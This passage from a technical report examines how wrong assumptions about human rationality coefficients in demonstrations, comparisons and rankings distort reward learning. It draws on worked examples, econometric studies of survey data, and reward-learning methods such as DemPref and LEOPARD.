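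The ratio between the assumed coefficients matters, but their common level matters only if a prior or a fixed length limits the size of the reward. Suppose the rug's owner has a true β of 0.2 in demonstrations and 1 in comparisons. If a designer assumes 1 and 5, both values are five times too high, and the learner infers the true reward at a fifth of its size. Assuming 1 for both is correct for comparisons, but the learner may then get the order of the weights wrong.

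### The pooled estimate as a weighted average

The derivation and numbers in this part are the author's own calculation. Let w* be the true weights, bᵢ the true β of type i and aᵢ the assumed one. Type i supplies nᵢ choices, each from a set of options. If the returns within each set are close together, the approximation used earlier for comparisons extends to choice sets of any size. The learner's expected log loss on type i is then

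Lᵢ(w) ≈ constant + (nᵢ/2) · (aᵢ w − bᵢ w*)ᵀ Cᵢ (aᵢ w − bᵢ w*),

where Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of the features within a choice set, averaged over the sets. Taking aᵢ out of both brackets gives

Lᵢ(w) ≈ constant + ½ · (w − kᵢ w*)ᵀ Iᵢ (w − kᵢ w*), with Iᵢ = nᵢ · aᵢ² · Cᵢ.

The matrix Iᵢ is the information that the learner attributes to type i. It measures how quickly the fit to that type worsens as w moves away from kᵢ w*. The learner minimises the sum of the losses, which happens where Σ Iᵢ (w − kᵢ w*) = 0, so

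pooled estimate = (Σ Iᵢ)⁻¹ · (Σ kᵢ Iᵢ) · w*.

If the features are uncorrelated, the pooled estimate of each feature's weight is the true weight times a weighted average of the factors kᵢ. Each feedback type counts in proportion to its information about that feature.

Suppose the owner gives a weight of 2 to staying off the rug and 1 to keeping it clean. Demonstrations carry information of 9 about the first weight and 1 about the second, and comparisons carry 1 and 9. The learner assumes the demonstrator is five times as rational as they really are, so k is 0.2 for demonstrations. It uses the right β for comparisons, so k is 1 for comparisons.

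| | Weight on staying off the rug | Weight on cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 1 |
| Demonstrations alone | 0.4 (information 9) | 0.2 (information 1) |
| Comparisons alone | 2 (information 1) | 1 (information 9) |
| Pooled | (9 × 0.4 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 0.56 | (1 × 0.2 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 0.92 |

Either feedback type alone gives weights in the right order, but pooling the two reverses that order. A robot that must choose between one unit of time on the rug and one unit of dirt will therefore drive onto the rug, and the owner loses 1. With these amounts of information, the order reverses once the demonstrator is more than about 2.4 times as noisy as the learner assumes.

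An example that can be solved without approximation shows how this happens. Suppose the owner makes 100 choices in demonstrations and 100 in comparisons, each between two options that differ by one unit of one feature. In demonstrations, 90 choices concern the rug and 10 the dirt. In comparisons, 10 concern the rug and 90 the dirt. The true β is 0.2 for demonstrations and 1 for comparisons, but the learner assumes 1 for both. The table shows the average share of choices in which the owner picks the better option.

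| | Choices about the rug | Choices about dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 60% of 90 | 55% of 10 |
| Comparisons | 88% of 10 | 73% of 90 |
| Together | 63% of 100 | 71% of 100 |

Because the learner assumes the same β for both types of feedback, it pools all 200 choices and uses only the percentages in the last row. From these it infers weights of 0.52 and 0.91, close to the approximation's 0.56 and 0.92. The owner is more consistent about the rug than about dirt in each type of feedback, but less consistent in the combined data. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

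Other assumed values give the following results for the same data.

| Assumed β for demonstrations | Assumed β for comparisons | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (true) | 1 (true) | (2.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | 5 | (0.40, 0.20) |
| 1 | 1 | (0.52, 0.91) |
| 0.04 | 1 | (2.29, 1.00) |

### Why more data may not help

If the designer collects more feedback of both types in the same proportions, the percentages settle around the same averages and the estimate stays wrong. Changing the proportions can make the estimate better or worse. The next table keeps the 100 comparisons and varies the number of demonstrated choices, nine-tenths of which always concern the rug. The learner still assumes β = 1.

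| Demonstrated choices | Inferred weights | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, 1.00) | Right |
| 10 | (1.08, 0.99) | Right |
| 100 | (0.52, 0.91) | Wrong |
| 1,000 | (0.41, 0.56) | Wrong |
| 10,000 | (0.40, 0.26) | Right |

A designer who starts with the comparisons and adds 100 demonstrated choices makes the result worse, although the demonstrations alone would have given the right order. The order becomes right again only when the demonstrations far outnumber the comparisons about both features.

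In this example the designer could notice a mistake, because the learner predicts that the owner will stay off the rug in 63% of choices of either type, when the real figures are 60% and 88%. That discrepancy makes it possible to estimate the ratio from data. But if all the demonstrations concerned the rug and all the comparisons concerned dirt, the learner would infer weights of 0.4 and 1. These weights are in the wrong order but reproduce every percentage exactly, so the designer could not detect the mistake from the data.

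### When the direction survives

The pooled estimate points in the true direction for every possible reward only if Σ kᵢ Iᵢ is a multiple of Σ Iᵢ. With two feedback types, this happens only when the factors kᵢ are equal or the information matrices Iᵢ are proportional, meaning that both types give information about the same features in the same proportions. Every weight then shrinks or grows by the same average factor. With three or more types, the errors can also cancel by coincidence.

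Designers usually pool feedback types because each provides information the others miss, so it isn't safe to assume that the types carry proportional information. The more the types complement each other, the more a wrong ratio between their rationality coefficients can distort the learned reward.

When features are uncorrelated, each weight is multiplied by an average of the factors, so the ratio between two weights can't change by more than the largest factor divided by the smallest. A designer who knows that this quotient is at most 2 can be sure that the learner will correctly order any two weights when one is more than twice the other.

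Correlated features remove this protection. Suppose the true weights are 2 for staying off the rug and 0.2 for keeping it clean, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9 in the demonstrations and none in the comparisons. Both feedback types carry information of 1 about each weight, and the demonstrator is again five times as noisy as assumed. The formula then gives weights of 1.36 and −0.31. The demonstrations fit better when the sum of the weights is lower, so the learner reduces each by more than half a unit. This makes the smaller weight negative, so the robot prefers a dirty rug.

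### Too high and too low are not symmetrical

The information Iᵢ contains the square of the assumed β, so overestimating β for one feedback type gives that type more influence over the result as well as the wrong target. Underestimating β also gives the type a wrong target, but its influence shrinks faster than the target grows.

Suppose demonstrations and comparisons would carry equal information about a feature if the learner used the true β for both. If the learner assumes five times the true β for demonstrations alone, its estimate of the feature's weight is 0.23 times the true weight. If it assumes a fifth of the true β, the estimate is 1.15 times the true weight. By the same approximation, underestimating β can raise the estimate to at most 1.21 times the true weight, and as the assumed β approaches zero, the estimate returns to the true weight because the learner ignores the demonstrations.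 As the assumed β rises above the true value, the estimate keeps shrinking towards zero.

This supports Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess a low β, but for a different reason than theirs and only for features that another feedback type also covers. If only the demonstrations are informative about a feature, setting their β to a fifth of its true value makes that feature's weight five times too large relative to the others. A designer who suspects that one type is very noisy can set its β low, as long as the other types cover every feature that matters.

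### How economists combine trips and survey answers

Economists who forecast travel demand met the same problem when they tried to combine two kinds of data. Revealed preferences are the trips people took. Stated preferences are their answers to survey questions about hypothetical trips. Economists analyse both with the logit model, which is another name for the Boltzmann choice model. Surveys can vary price and travel time independently, whereas the two often rise and fall together on real journeys. Surveys can also ask about services that don't exist yet. But there is no reason to expect survey answers and real trips to be equally noisy.

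Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, proposed fitting one model to both observed choices and survey answers while allowing for the biases and random errors in the answers. In a study of how commuters travel to work, they found that the corrected stated intentions could help predict behaviour. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, describe the method as a joint likelihood in which each source has a relative scale factor, estimated along with the weights. They explain that the scale factors are needed because noisier observations should count for less, and a model that counts them all equally can give biased coefficients.

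Numbers are available from an application to a rail route, by Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. The rail operator wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by putting more comfortable carriages on its trains, which only four of the 26 daily services had. The researchers asked rail, bus and car travellers about their actual trip and about hypothetical changes to the service. In their model, the value V of an option determines actual choices, and µ · V determines survey choices. In the terms used here,

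µ = β for survey answers / β for actual trips.

They estimated µ at 1.33, which would make survey answers somewhat less noisy than trips. The estimate did not differ significantly from 1, so in this case a model with equal noise might have done about as well.

A relative scale factor can't correct every disagreement between two sources. The value of time, which is the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour, equals the weight on time divided by the weight on cost. Rescaling both weights leaves this ratio unchanged. For business trips, Morikawa and colleagues found a value of about 1,500 yen an hour from actual trips, 400 yen from survey answers and 560 yen from the combined data. The first two figures rest on imprecise estimates, but different noise levels alone can't explain such a large gap between them.

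Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, introduced marketing researchers to a test for comparing datasets with unequal noise. They point out that such datasets produce coefficients of different sizes even when the underlying preferences are identical, so one should test separately whether the preferences match and whether the scales match. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, state that researchers must rule out a difference in noise alone before concluding that two sources reflect different preferences. They add that researchers can estimate the ratio of two sources' scales, but not either scale by itself.

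The test compares a fit in which each dataset has its own weights with a fit in which the datasets share weights up to a scale factor. If the second fit is much worse, the datasets differ in more than noise. Morikawa and colleagues published the log-likelihoods needed for this test, and this report's author calculated the result from them. The separate models have log-likelihoods of −149.25 and −271.18, which add up to −420.43, and the joint model has a log-likelihood of −427.59. Twice the difference is 14.3, with three degrees of freedom. If only the noise differed, a gap this large would occur in about one in 400 samples.

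That is fairly strong evidence against a difference in scale alone, though its strength is overstated because the same people answered several survey questions. The two models also describe different groups, because the survey model left out rail passengers, who may value time and money differently from bus and car travellers. The same could happen in reward learning if trained operators give the demonstrations and members of the public answer the comparisons.

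Bradley and Daly report a case in which the order of two weights changed. About 300 Stockholm bus commuters each ranked nine designs for a bus service. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as eight successive choices and gave each position its own scale factor, as if the data came from eight sources. The choices at lower positions were much noisier.

| | Fare 20% higher | Bus clean inside and out | Both together |
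|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise assumed | −0.58 | 0.39 | −0.20 |
| Separate scale factors | −2.15 | 2.92 | 0.77 |

When the model assumes equal noise at every ranking position, it implies that commuters would rather keep the old fare than pay 20% more for a clean bus, but adding separate scale factors reverses this preference. The commuters' true weights are unknown, but the model with separate scale factors fits far better, with a log-likelihood 117 units higher for seven additional parameters. When Bradley and Daly applied the same analysis to simulated rankings with equal noise at every position, they found no significant differences in scale, so the method did not create the effect. Giving each position its own weights improved the fit further, so the positions differed in more than noise, and the scaled weights may not be the true ones either.

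### The ratio in DemPref

Designers of reward-learning systems have usually set the ratio by hand, and a system with one β for all feedback sets it to 1. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, gave demonstrations a coefficient of their own. Their method, DemPref, first turns one or more demonstrations into a rough belief about the weights and then refines it with comparisons that the robot selects. The belief after the demonstrations is

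P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) · exp(βᴰ · w · Σ Φ(ξ)),

where Φ(ξ) holds the features of a demonstrated trajectory and the sum runs over the demonstrations. The formula for comparisons has no coefficient, so their β is 1.

Bıyık and colleagues set βᴰ to 0.02 by default, so DemPref assumes a coefficient 50 times as high for comparisons as for demonstrations. In one experiment they raised βᴰ to 0.2, which lowered the ratio to 5, because the demonstration was the best trajectory available to a simulated user and was free of a human operator's noise and biases. If the returns of two trajectories differ by 10, a person with β = 1 almost always picks the better one, while a person with β = 0.02 picks it 55% of the time.

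In simulation, DemPref with one demonstration and ten comparisons estimated the weights as accurately as a learner without demonstrations did after 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a task with a robot arm called Fetch. The score was the cosine of the angle between the true and inferred weights, so a harmless rescaling doesn't affect it but a change of direction does.

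These simulations favoured the assumed ratio. The simulated users answered comparisons with a true β of 1, exactly as the learner assumed. An optimiser produced the demonstrations, so they were probably much better than a β of 0.02 suggests. Underestimating β for demonstrations is safer than overestimating it as long as the comparisons cover all the features, and here the robot chose comparisons to reduce its remaining uncertainty. So the experiments show that cautious use of demonstrations can work, but they don't show that 50 is the right ratio for people. People may demonstrate badly with these controls, since many of the 15 participants in one study struggled to steer the real Fetch arm from a keyboard.

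Three demonstrations worked better than one in Lunar Lander and, early on, in the driving task, but worse on the Fetch arm. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the arm being hard to demonstrate well, because poor demonstrations concentrate the belief on the wrong reward functions and the comparisons then have to correct it.

The printed formula suggests a further reason, because it leaves out the Boltzmann model's denominator, the sum over all possible trajectories. Suppose every path across the room scores 5 for smoothness. A demonstration then carries no information about how much the person values smoothness. In the full model, the smoothness factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Without the denominator, each demonstration raises the inferred weight on smoothness. Even perfect demonstrations can therefore mislead the learner, and three have three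 times the effect of one. A small βᴰ limits this effect as well as the effect of noise, so it doesn't measure only the demonstrator's rationality. Adding comparisons gradually corrects the error, because their influence grows while that of the demonstrations stays fixed.

DemPref also limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so the overall level of the coefficients matters. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues mention that one could also add a coefficient to the comparisons and learn it from the answers.

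### Demonstrations as orderings

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the sum over all possible trajectories in another way. Their method, LEOPARD, represents all feedback as orderings of trajectories that the learner has actually seen. A comparison is an ordering of two. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done itself, and a demonstration of what to avoid ranks below it. For each trajectory in an ordering, the model contains one Boltzmann choice:

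P = exp(βⱼ · R(τ)) / [exp(βⱼ · R(τ)) + Σ exp(βⱼ · R(τ′))], where the sum runs over the trajectories τ′ ranked below τ.

Here R is the learned reward, which can be a neural network, and βⱼ is the coefficient of the j-th piece of feedback. Brown and colleagues advise using equal coefficients for feedback of the same type from the same source, such as two comparisons by one person. They don't restrict the ratio between the coefficients of different types, so the designer has to choose it.

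Even with equal coefficients, a demonstration needs a larger reward lead than a comparison to reach the same probability, because it competes with many more trajectories. With β = 1, any lead gives the better option in a comparison a probability above one half. A demonstration that competes with 100 agent trajectories that all have the same reward needs a lead of more than 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. A fair ratio between the two coefficients therefore depends on how many trajectories the agent has produced as well as on how carefully people give each type of feedback.

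Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss falls below log 2, about 0.69, the learned reward matches every ordering in the feedback. This holds for any positive coefficients, because each choice must then have a probability above one half, which requires the preferred trajectory to have the highest reward in its set. When the feedback is consistent and the reward model is flexible enough, a wrong ratio between the coefficients can't reverse any pair ranked in the feedback. It can still change the sizes of the reward gaps and the rewards of trajectories outside the feedback.

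Noisy people contradict themselves, however. If a comparison favours one trajectory and a demonstration favours the other, at least one of the two choices must have a probability of one half or less, so the loss can't fall below log 2. In the simplest conflict, with one choice of each type between the same two trajectories, the trajectory favoured by the type with the higher assumed β gets the higher reward.

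Brown and colleagues used artificial feedback in their experiments. They sampled each comparison from the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, and took demonstrations from an agent trained on the true reward. With a limited amount of feedback, LEOPARD outperformed the common practice of training on demonstrations first and then on comparisons, and a mixture of feedback types often worked better than a single type. But trained agents make different mistakes from people using clumsy controls, so the experiments provide little evidence about which ratio a designer should choose for human demonstrators.

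## When noise varies within one feedback type

A designer who fits one β to demonstrations and another to comparisons still assumes that all comparisons are equally noisy. The Boltzmann model accounts for comparisons that are hard because the two rewards are close, but not for comparisons that are hard for other reasons, such as a long recording or an unfamiliar subject.

Suppose outcomes A, C and B have true rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The owner compares A with B using long recordings, with a β of 0.25, and compares C with B using short recordings, with a β of 1. The learner assumes a β of 1 for both comparisons.

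| Comparison | True gap | True β | How often the owner picks the better one | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.75 |
| C or B | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |

With B at 0, the learner infers a reward of 0.75 for A and 1 for C. A robot choosing between A and C therefore picks C, and its owner loses 2 units of reward. More answers to the same questions only make the learner surer that C is better. Fitting a single β to all the comparisons doesn't change the order either. At an assumed β of 0.25, for example, the learner infers 3 for A and 4 for C.

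A direct comparison of A with C would help. If the owner answers it as often as the other two comparisons, again with a β of 0.25, they pick A 62% of the time. The learner then infers rewards of about 1.01 for A and 0.74 for C, which puts them in the right order. No set of rewards fits all three percentages at a single β, so the designer can also see that something is wrong.

In other cases the outcomes keep their order, but the spacing between their rewards changes. Suppose the true rewards are now 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

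| Comparison | True gap | True β | How often the owner picks the better one | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 2 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.5 |
| B or C | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 |

The learner infers 1.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The order is still correct because each comparison links two neighbours and both inferred gaps are still positive. But suppose the robot can either deliver B for certain or take a 50/50 gamble between A and C. The gamble's true value is 1.5 and B's is 1, but the learner values the gamble at only 0.75. The robot therefore chooses B, and the owner loses 0.5 on average.

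### Noise that has nothing to do with the question

In both examples, the noise depends on which outcomes the owner is comparing. Noise can also vary for reasons unrelated to the question, such as tiredness. If the questions come in random order, tiredness affects them all equally, so two pairs with the same reward gap produce the same share of mistakes.

Noise varied over the course of a Dutch food survey in which each respondent chose between two meals 18 times, with the questions in random order. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, first fitted a separate noise level for each position in the sequence. In a group of 1,206 people, answers were noisiest at the second question, where β was 57% of its value at the 14th, the least noisy. They then fitted a model in which each person moves between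 phases of careful and random answering. About 17% of the group started out answering at random and took five questions on average to settle in, while about 5% were answering at random from fatigue by the end.

Allowing for these phases increased the magnitude of all eight weights by almost the same factor, between 1.27 and 1.32. The weight on a healthy meal went from 4.96 to 6.43, and the weight on a price of ten euros from −2.15 to −2.76. For this group, ignoring the changes in noise was therefore close to a harmless rescaling of the weights. In two other groups, which saw more detailed health information, the factors were mostly between 1.4 and 1.6.

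The rescaling is only approximate, because a mixture of careful and random answers doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula at any β. Suppose annotators answer half of all questions at random and the rest with a β of 1. They pick the better option at most 75% of the time, however large the reward gap, so the learner shrinks large gaps by a larger factor than small ones. It estimates true gaps of 1 and 4 as 0.47 and 1.05.

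This distortion can even make the learner rank outcomes in the wrong order when it has to add gaps together. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and B is better than C by 1. The learner adds its estimates of these two gaps and puts A 0.94 above C. If D is better than C by 2.5 and the two are compared directly, the learner puts D only 0.91 above C. It therefore ranks A above D, although D is better by 0.5. Christiano and colleagues' model assumes that a fixed share of answers is random, which corrects for this if the designer gets the share right.

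### Rankings get noisier towards the bottom

In a ranking, noise depends on the options. People usually know what they like best, but take less care in ordering options they would never choose. As the Stockholm bus survey showed, assuming the same β at every position can reverse the inferred order of two options.

For that survey, Bradley and Daly used a separate coefficient for each position, a remedy that Hausman and Ruud (1987) had proposed in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*. In the Plackett-Luce formula, βₖ replaces β in the choice of the k-th item, and researchers usually set β₁ to 1.

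Castelein and colleagues fitted this model to a survey in which 2,261 people in the Netherlands ranked 16 political goals. They report noise levels, which are the inverse of β.

| Position in the ranking | β relative to the first choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 0.39 |
| 15 (the last choice, between two goals) | 0.22 |

A person choosing between two goals whose rewards differ by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time with a β of 1 and 55% of the time with a β of 0.22. The model with separate coefficients fits much better than the one with a single β. Its log-likelihood is 176 units higher, and it has 14 more parameters.

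The goals stayed in nearly the same order, but the gaps between their weights changed. Castelein and colleagues set the weight for taking good care of immigrants to 0, and the weights below are relative to that goal.

| Goal | One β for all positions | A β for each position | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain order | 2.45 | 4.04 | 1.6 |
| More say in politics | 1.20 | 2.32 | 1.9 |
| Defence forces | −0.77 | −2.22 | 2.9 |

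Fitting a single β treats careless sorting at the bottom as near-indifference, which shrinks the gaps there more than the gaps at the top. This can change a decision under uncertainty. For example, suppose the choice is between a policy that is certain to improve the care of immigrants and a gamble with a 30% chance of maintaining order and a 70% chance of strengthening the defence forces. The gamble is worth 0.20 more than the certain policy under the single-β weights, but 0.34 less under the weights that allow for each position's noise.

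People also differ in how far down a list they can rank. *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* (Fok, Paap and van Dijk, 2012) treats each person as ranking some number of top places accurately and filling in the rest at random, and infers that number from the data. Castelein and colleagues applied a version of this model to the political goals and estimated that about 92% of people were still ranking accurately at ninth place, and about half at the last choice.

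These percentages depend on treating everybody as either accurate or random. Castelein and colleagues got a better fit from a model that adds an intermediate phase, where people are 2.29 times as noisy as at the start, and lets people become accurate again near the bottom. In that model, fewer than a third of people are still in their most accurate phase at ninth place. The model also fits better than Hausman and Ruud's, which has five more parameters but assumes that everyone loses accuracy at the same rate.

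Unusual tastes can look like noise in such models. Fok and colleagues had estimated that 4% of people couldn't identify their favourite goal. When Castelein and colleagues let preferences differ between people, that group disappeared. A reward learner that fits one reward to many annotators could likewise give a low β to a careful person who disagrees with the majority.

The fall in β towards the bottom of a ranking may, however, come from assuming the wrong noise distribution rather than from carelessness. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, simulated people who ranked options exactly by value, where each person's value for an option was a shared reward plus random variation. When the variation followed the Gumbel distribution, fitting Hausman and Ruud's model correctly gave equal coefficients. With normally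 distributed variation and five options, the estimated coefficients for the second, third and fourth choices were 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63 times the coefficient for the first.

Luce's axiom explains this. The Plackett-Luce model can split a ranking into independent choices only if knowing which option came first gives no information about the order of the others, and among the usual noise distributions only the Gumbel has this property. Researchers who test for equal coefficients can therefore find carelessness where there is none. In Yan and Yoo's simulations with three options, normally distributed noise and 500 people, the standard test rejected equal coefficients 78% of the time, although its false alarm rate should be only 5%.

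The fall to 0.22 in the Dutch data is steeper than any in these simulations, but people there ranked 16 items rather than five, so the results can't be compared directly. Nair, Bhat and colleagues argue that a model with normal noise uses rankings better than the Plackett-Luce model does.

### What dropping the lower ranks costs

A simpler response to noisy lower ranks is to keep only the first choice or the first few. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, this only makes the estimates less precise. Yan and Yoo measured the loss of precision in simulations with five options and 100 people.

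| Places used | Typical error in a weight of 1 |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.26 |
| First two | 0.18 |
| First three | 0.16 |
| Full ranking | 0.14 |

To get the same precision from first choices alone, the designer would need about 300 people.

The loss is greater for outcomes that nobody likes. A person with the average Dutch weights would put the defence forces first in only about one ranking in 3,500. First choices therefore contain almost no information about how much worse that goal is than the goals ranked near it. A robot needs this information when it has to choose the lesser of two bad outcomes.

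In return, the designer avoids the distortion from careless sorting. Fok and colleagues compromise by using as many places as each person seems able to rank. They report that this is more precise than using first choices alone if at least some people can rank more than one item, and that it avoids the bias from those who can't.

Dropping ranks helps less when the problem is the shape of the noise. In one of Yan and Yoo's examples, three options have true rewards of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and the noise is normally distributed. With unlimited data, the learner infers the following.

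| | Best option | Middle option | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.22 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| First choices only | 2.33 | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| Full rankings | 1.97 | 0.95 | 2.07 |

Yan and Yoo point out that first choices, unlike full rankings, give the right choice probabilities in this example. An economist who wants to predict sales would therefore drop the lower ranks. But a reward learner can tolerate estimates with the wrong overall size more easily than estimates with the wrong proportions, and here the full rankings come closer to the true ratio. A designer who drops the lower ranks should have some reason to think that people were careless about them.

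### Expertise that varies by question

An annotator may be reliable on one subject and close to guessing on another. *The expertise problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) treats this as a difficulty for learning from specialised feedback. Giving each annotator their own β doesn't solve it, because the same person needs different values of β for different questions.

Suppose a language model's answers vary in accuracy and style, and accuracy adds 2 to an answer's value while good style adds 1. Lay annotators judge style easily, with a β of 1, but struggle to check technical facts, so their β is 0.25 when two answers differ in accuracy. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout infers a weight of 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for style. It then trains the model to prefer well-written inaccurate answers to poorly written accurate ones, and hiring more annotators of the same kind doesn't correct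 this.

Hiring specialists helps if they answer enough of the questions. Suppose they have a β of 1 on both kinds of question. If they answer a quarter of the questions, the inferred weight on accuracy rises to 0.79, which is still too low. If they answer half, it rises to 1.11 and the order is right. A designer who knows which questions are technical can also give the lay answers to those questions a lower β. With the correct value of 0.25, the learner recovers the weight of 2 from lay annotators alone, though it needs more answers.

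### Lowering β where bias is likely

Sorting questions by subject still gives every answer to a question from the same kind of annotator the same β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* makes the coefficient depend on the answer too. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The learner then sets

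β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it.

The main experiment used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The curve is so steep that the method comes close to deleting every comparison the judge flags as suspect.

The researchers used two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, such as the tendency to think a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, and BRU has 205 questions covering eight. For each question, the researchers paired the correct response with a biased one. They generated the preferences themselves, with three votes for the biased response and one for the correct one. They trained a reward model on these votes and then used it to fine-tune a language model with seven billion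 parameters.

| | Correct answers, CogBias | Correct answers, BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a fixed β | about 2% | about 10% |
| Fine-tuned with a β for each comparison | 68% | 49% |

Without fine-tuning, the model answered 42% of the CogBias questions correctly. On CogBias, the advantage over a fixed β of 1 held when the votes were evenly split (83% against 48%) and when they favored the biased response five to one (54% against 2%). The BRU results come from only 21 test questions.

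Every fixed β the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1, failed. This is expected, because a single β can't overturn a three-to-one majority. With separate coefficients, the learner gives the correct response a higher reward exactly when the votes for it have a larger total β than the votes against it. If there are three biased votes for each correct one, the biased votes' average β must therefore be less than a third of the correct vote's.

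The same arithmetic explains why setting β from the question alone didn't help. All four votes on a question then have the same coefficient, so the biased majority still wins. The model answered 9% of the BRU questions correctly, no better than with a fixed β, compared with 55% when β depended only on the chosen response.

A β near 0 is an odd fit for these annotators because it implies nearly random choices, and they pick the biased response three times in four. The low value works here because it makes the learner ignore their votes and get its information about which response is better from the judge.

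The results for individual biases support this reading. On CogBias, the judge picked the more biased response 82% of the time on average. The share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers also needed a small set of labelled examples for each bias to correct judgments that pointed the wrong way.

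The researchers didn't compare their method with training directly on the judge's own choices, so the experiments don't show whether adjusting β has any advantage over replacing the annotators with the judge. The judge's task is also unusually clear in the simulated votes, because every pair contains one response with a known bias and one known to be correct. In ordinary feedback, a judge could mistake an unusual but sincere preference for a bias and give it a lower β. The researchers acknowledge this risk of paternalism.

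### Separate coefficients for each feature

In a demonstration, a person controls many things at once and may attend to only some of them. Someone carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes this by giving each feature its own coefficient:

P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(ξ)), where the sum runs over the features φᵢ and θᵢ is the true weight of feature i.

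The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people keep a feature within a narrow range when they attend to it. It judges each feature's variation against simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either cared about the feature or ignored it. It then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. The robot models the new demonstrations with a high β for the named feature and a low β for the others, and reverses these for the original demonstrations.

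Treating the two sets alike can distort the learned weights. Suppose a person ignores the laptop in ten demonstrations and then attends only to the laptop in five more. If each demonstration is equally informative and the learner assumes the same β for everything, its estimate is roughly an average over all 15. The laptop's weight is then a third of its true size and the other weights are two-thirds of theirs, so the laptop counts for half as much as it should relative to the rest.

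In simulation, a robot arm learned to carry a cup across a cluttered table from ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features. The robot could then request up to five more demonstrations. Asking about the features it had identified as neglected generally led to a better reward than asking about random features, though the advantage varied with the feature. Neglecting height above the table did little damage, because paths that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

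The researchers also tested the method with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after the robot had named the neglected feature. The score was the change in the true reward of the robot's highest-rated paths, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst paths.

| Condition | Same coefficient for all features | Separate coefficients |
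|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | – |
| Watching the robot's attempt | −0.016 | – |
| Robot names the feature | −0.017 | +0.021 |

When the robot named the feature, people said they concentrated on it, and they let the other features vary more. But the reward improved only when the learner's coefficients reflected this shift in attention. With a single coefficient, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse, as in the other two conditions.

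When the researchers also used separate coefficients in the conditions where the robot hadn't named a feature, the differences between the three conditions were no longer statistically significant. So most of the measured gain came from the coefficients rather than from better demonstrations. The gain was also small, about 2% of the range. The robot in this study always named the right feature, but a robot that misdiagnosed the problem would give a low β to a feature the person had demonstrated carefully.

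The method still has to assume how the coefficients of different features compare. The researchers use the same high value for every feature the person attends to. But people may control the tilt of a cup more precisely than its distance from a laptop, even when they are trying equally hard. If their β for the laptop is half their β for the cup, the learner infers half the true weight for the laptop, and no one can detect the mistake from the demonstrations alone.

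## How the coefficient can be estimated for each feedback type

With one type of feedback and an unknown reward, the data determine only the product of β and the reward. To estimate β separately, the designer needs additional information, such as a second type of feedback, a task with a known reward, a prior over rewards or a known penalty for effort.

### What a second feedback type adds

In the earlier pooling example, a learner that assumed β = 1 for both types inferred weights for the rug and dirt of (0.4, 0.2) from demonstrations alone and (2, 1) from comparisons alone. The two estimates point in the same direction, and the first is a fifth as long as the second. That fifth is the ratio of the coefficients. If the assumed values differ, the designer has to include them:

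β for demonstrations / β for comparisons = (assumed β × length of estimate, demonstrations) / (assumed β × length of estimate, comparisons).

The ratio of the two coefficients can be estimated without a calibration task. Their common scale stays unknown, but the ratio is more useful to know because a wrong ratio can reverse the order of the weights.

With little data, sampling error makes both estimates longer, and the noisier one grows more. In the earlier example, with 100 choices of each type, the typical length of the demonstration estimate rises from 0.45 to about 0.8. It is better to fit one set of weights and the ratio together, as economists do with trips and survey answers. When the true ratio is 0.2, a joint fit to these 200 choices estimates it with a standard error of about 0.14.

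That is barely enough to reject equal coefficients, because each feedback type has only ten choices about one of the features. At the expected percentages, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 4.9, against a usual threshold of 3.8. If each type's 100 choices were split evenly between the rug and dirt, the statistic would be 14.4.

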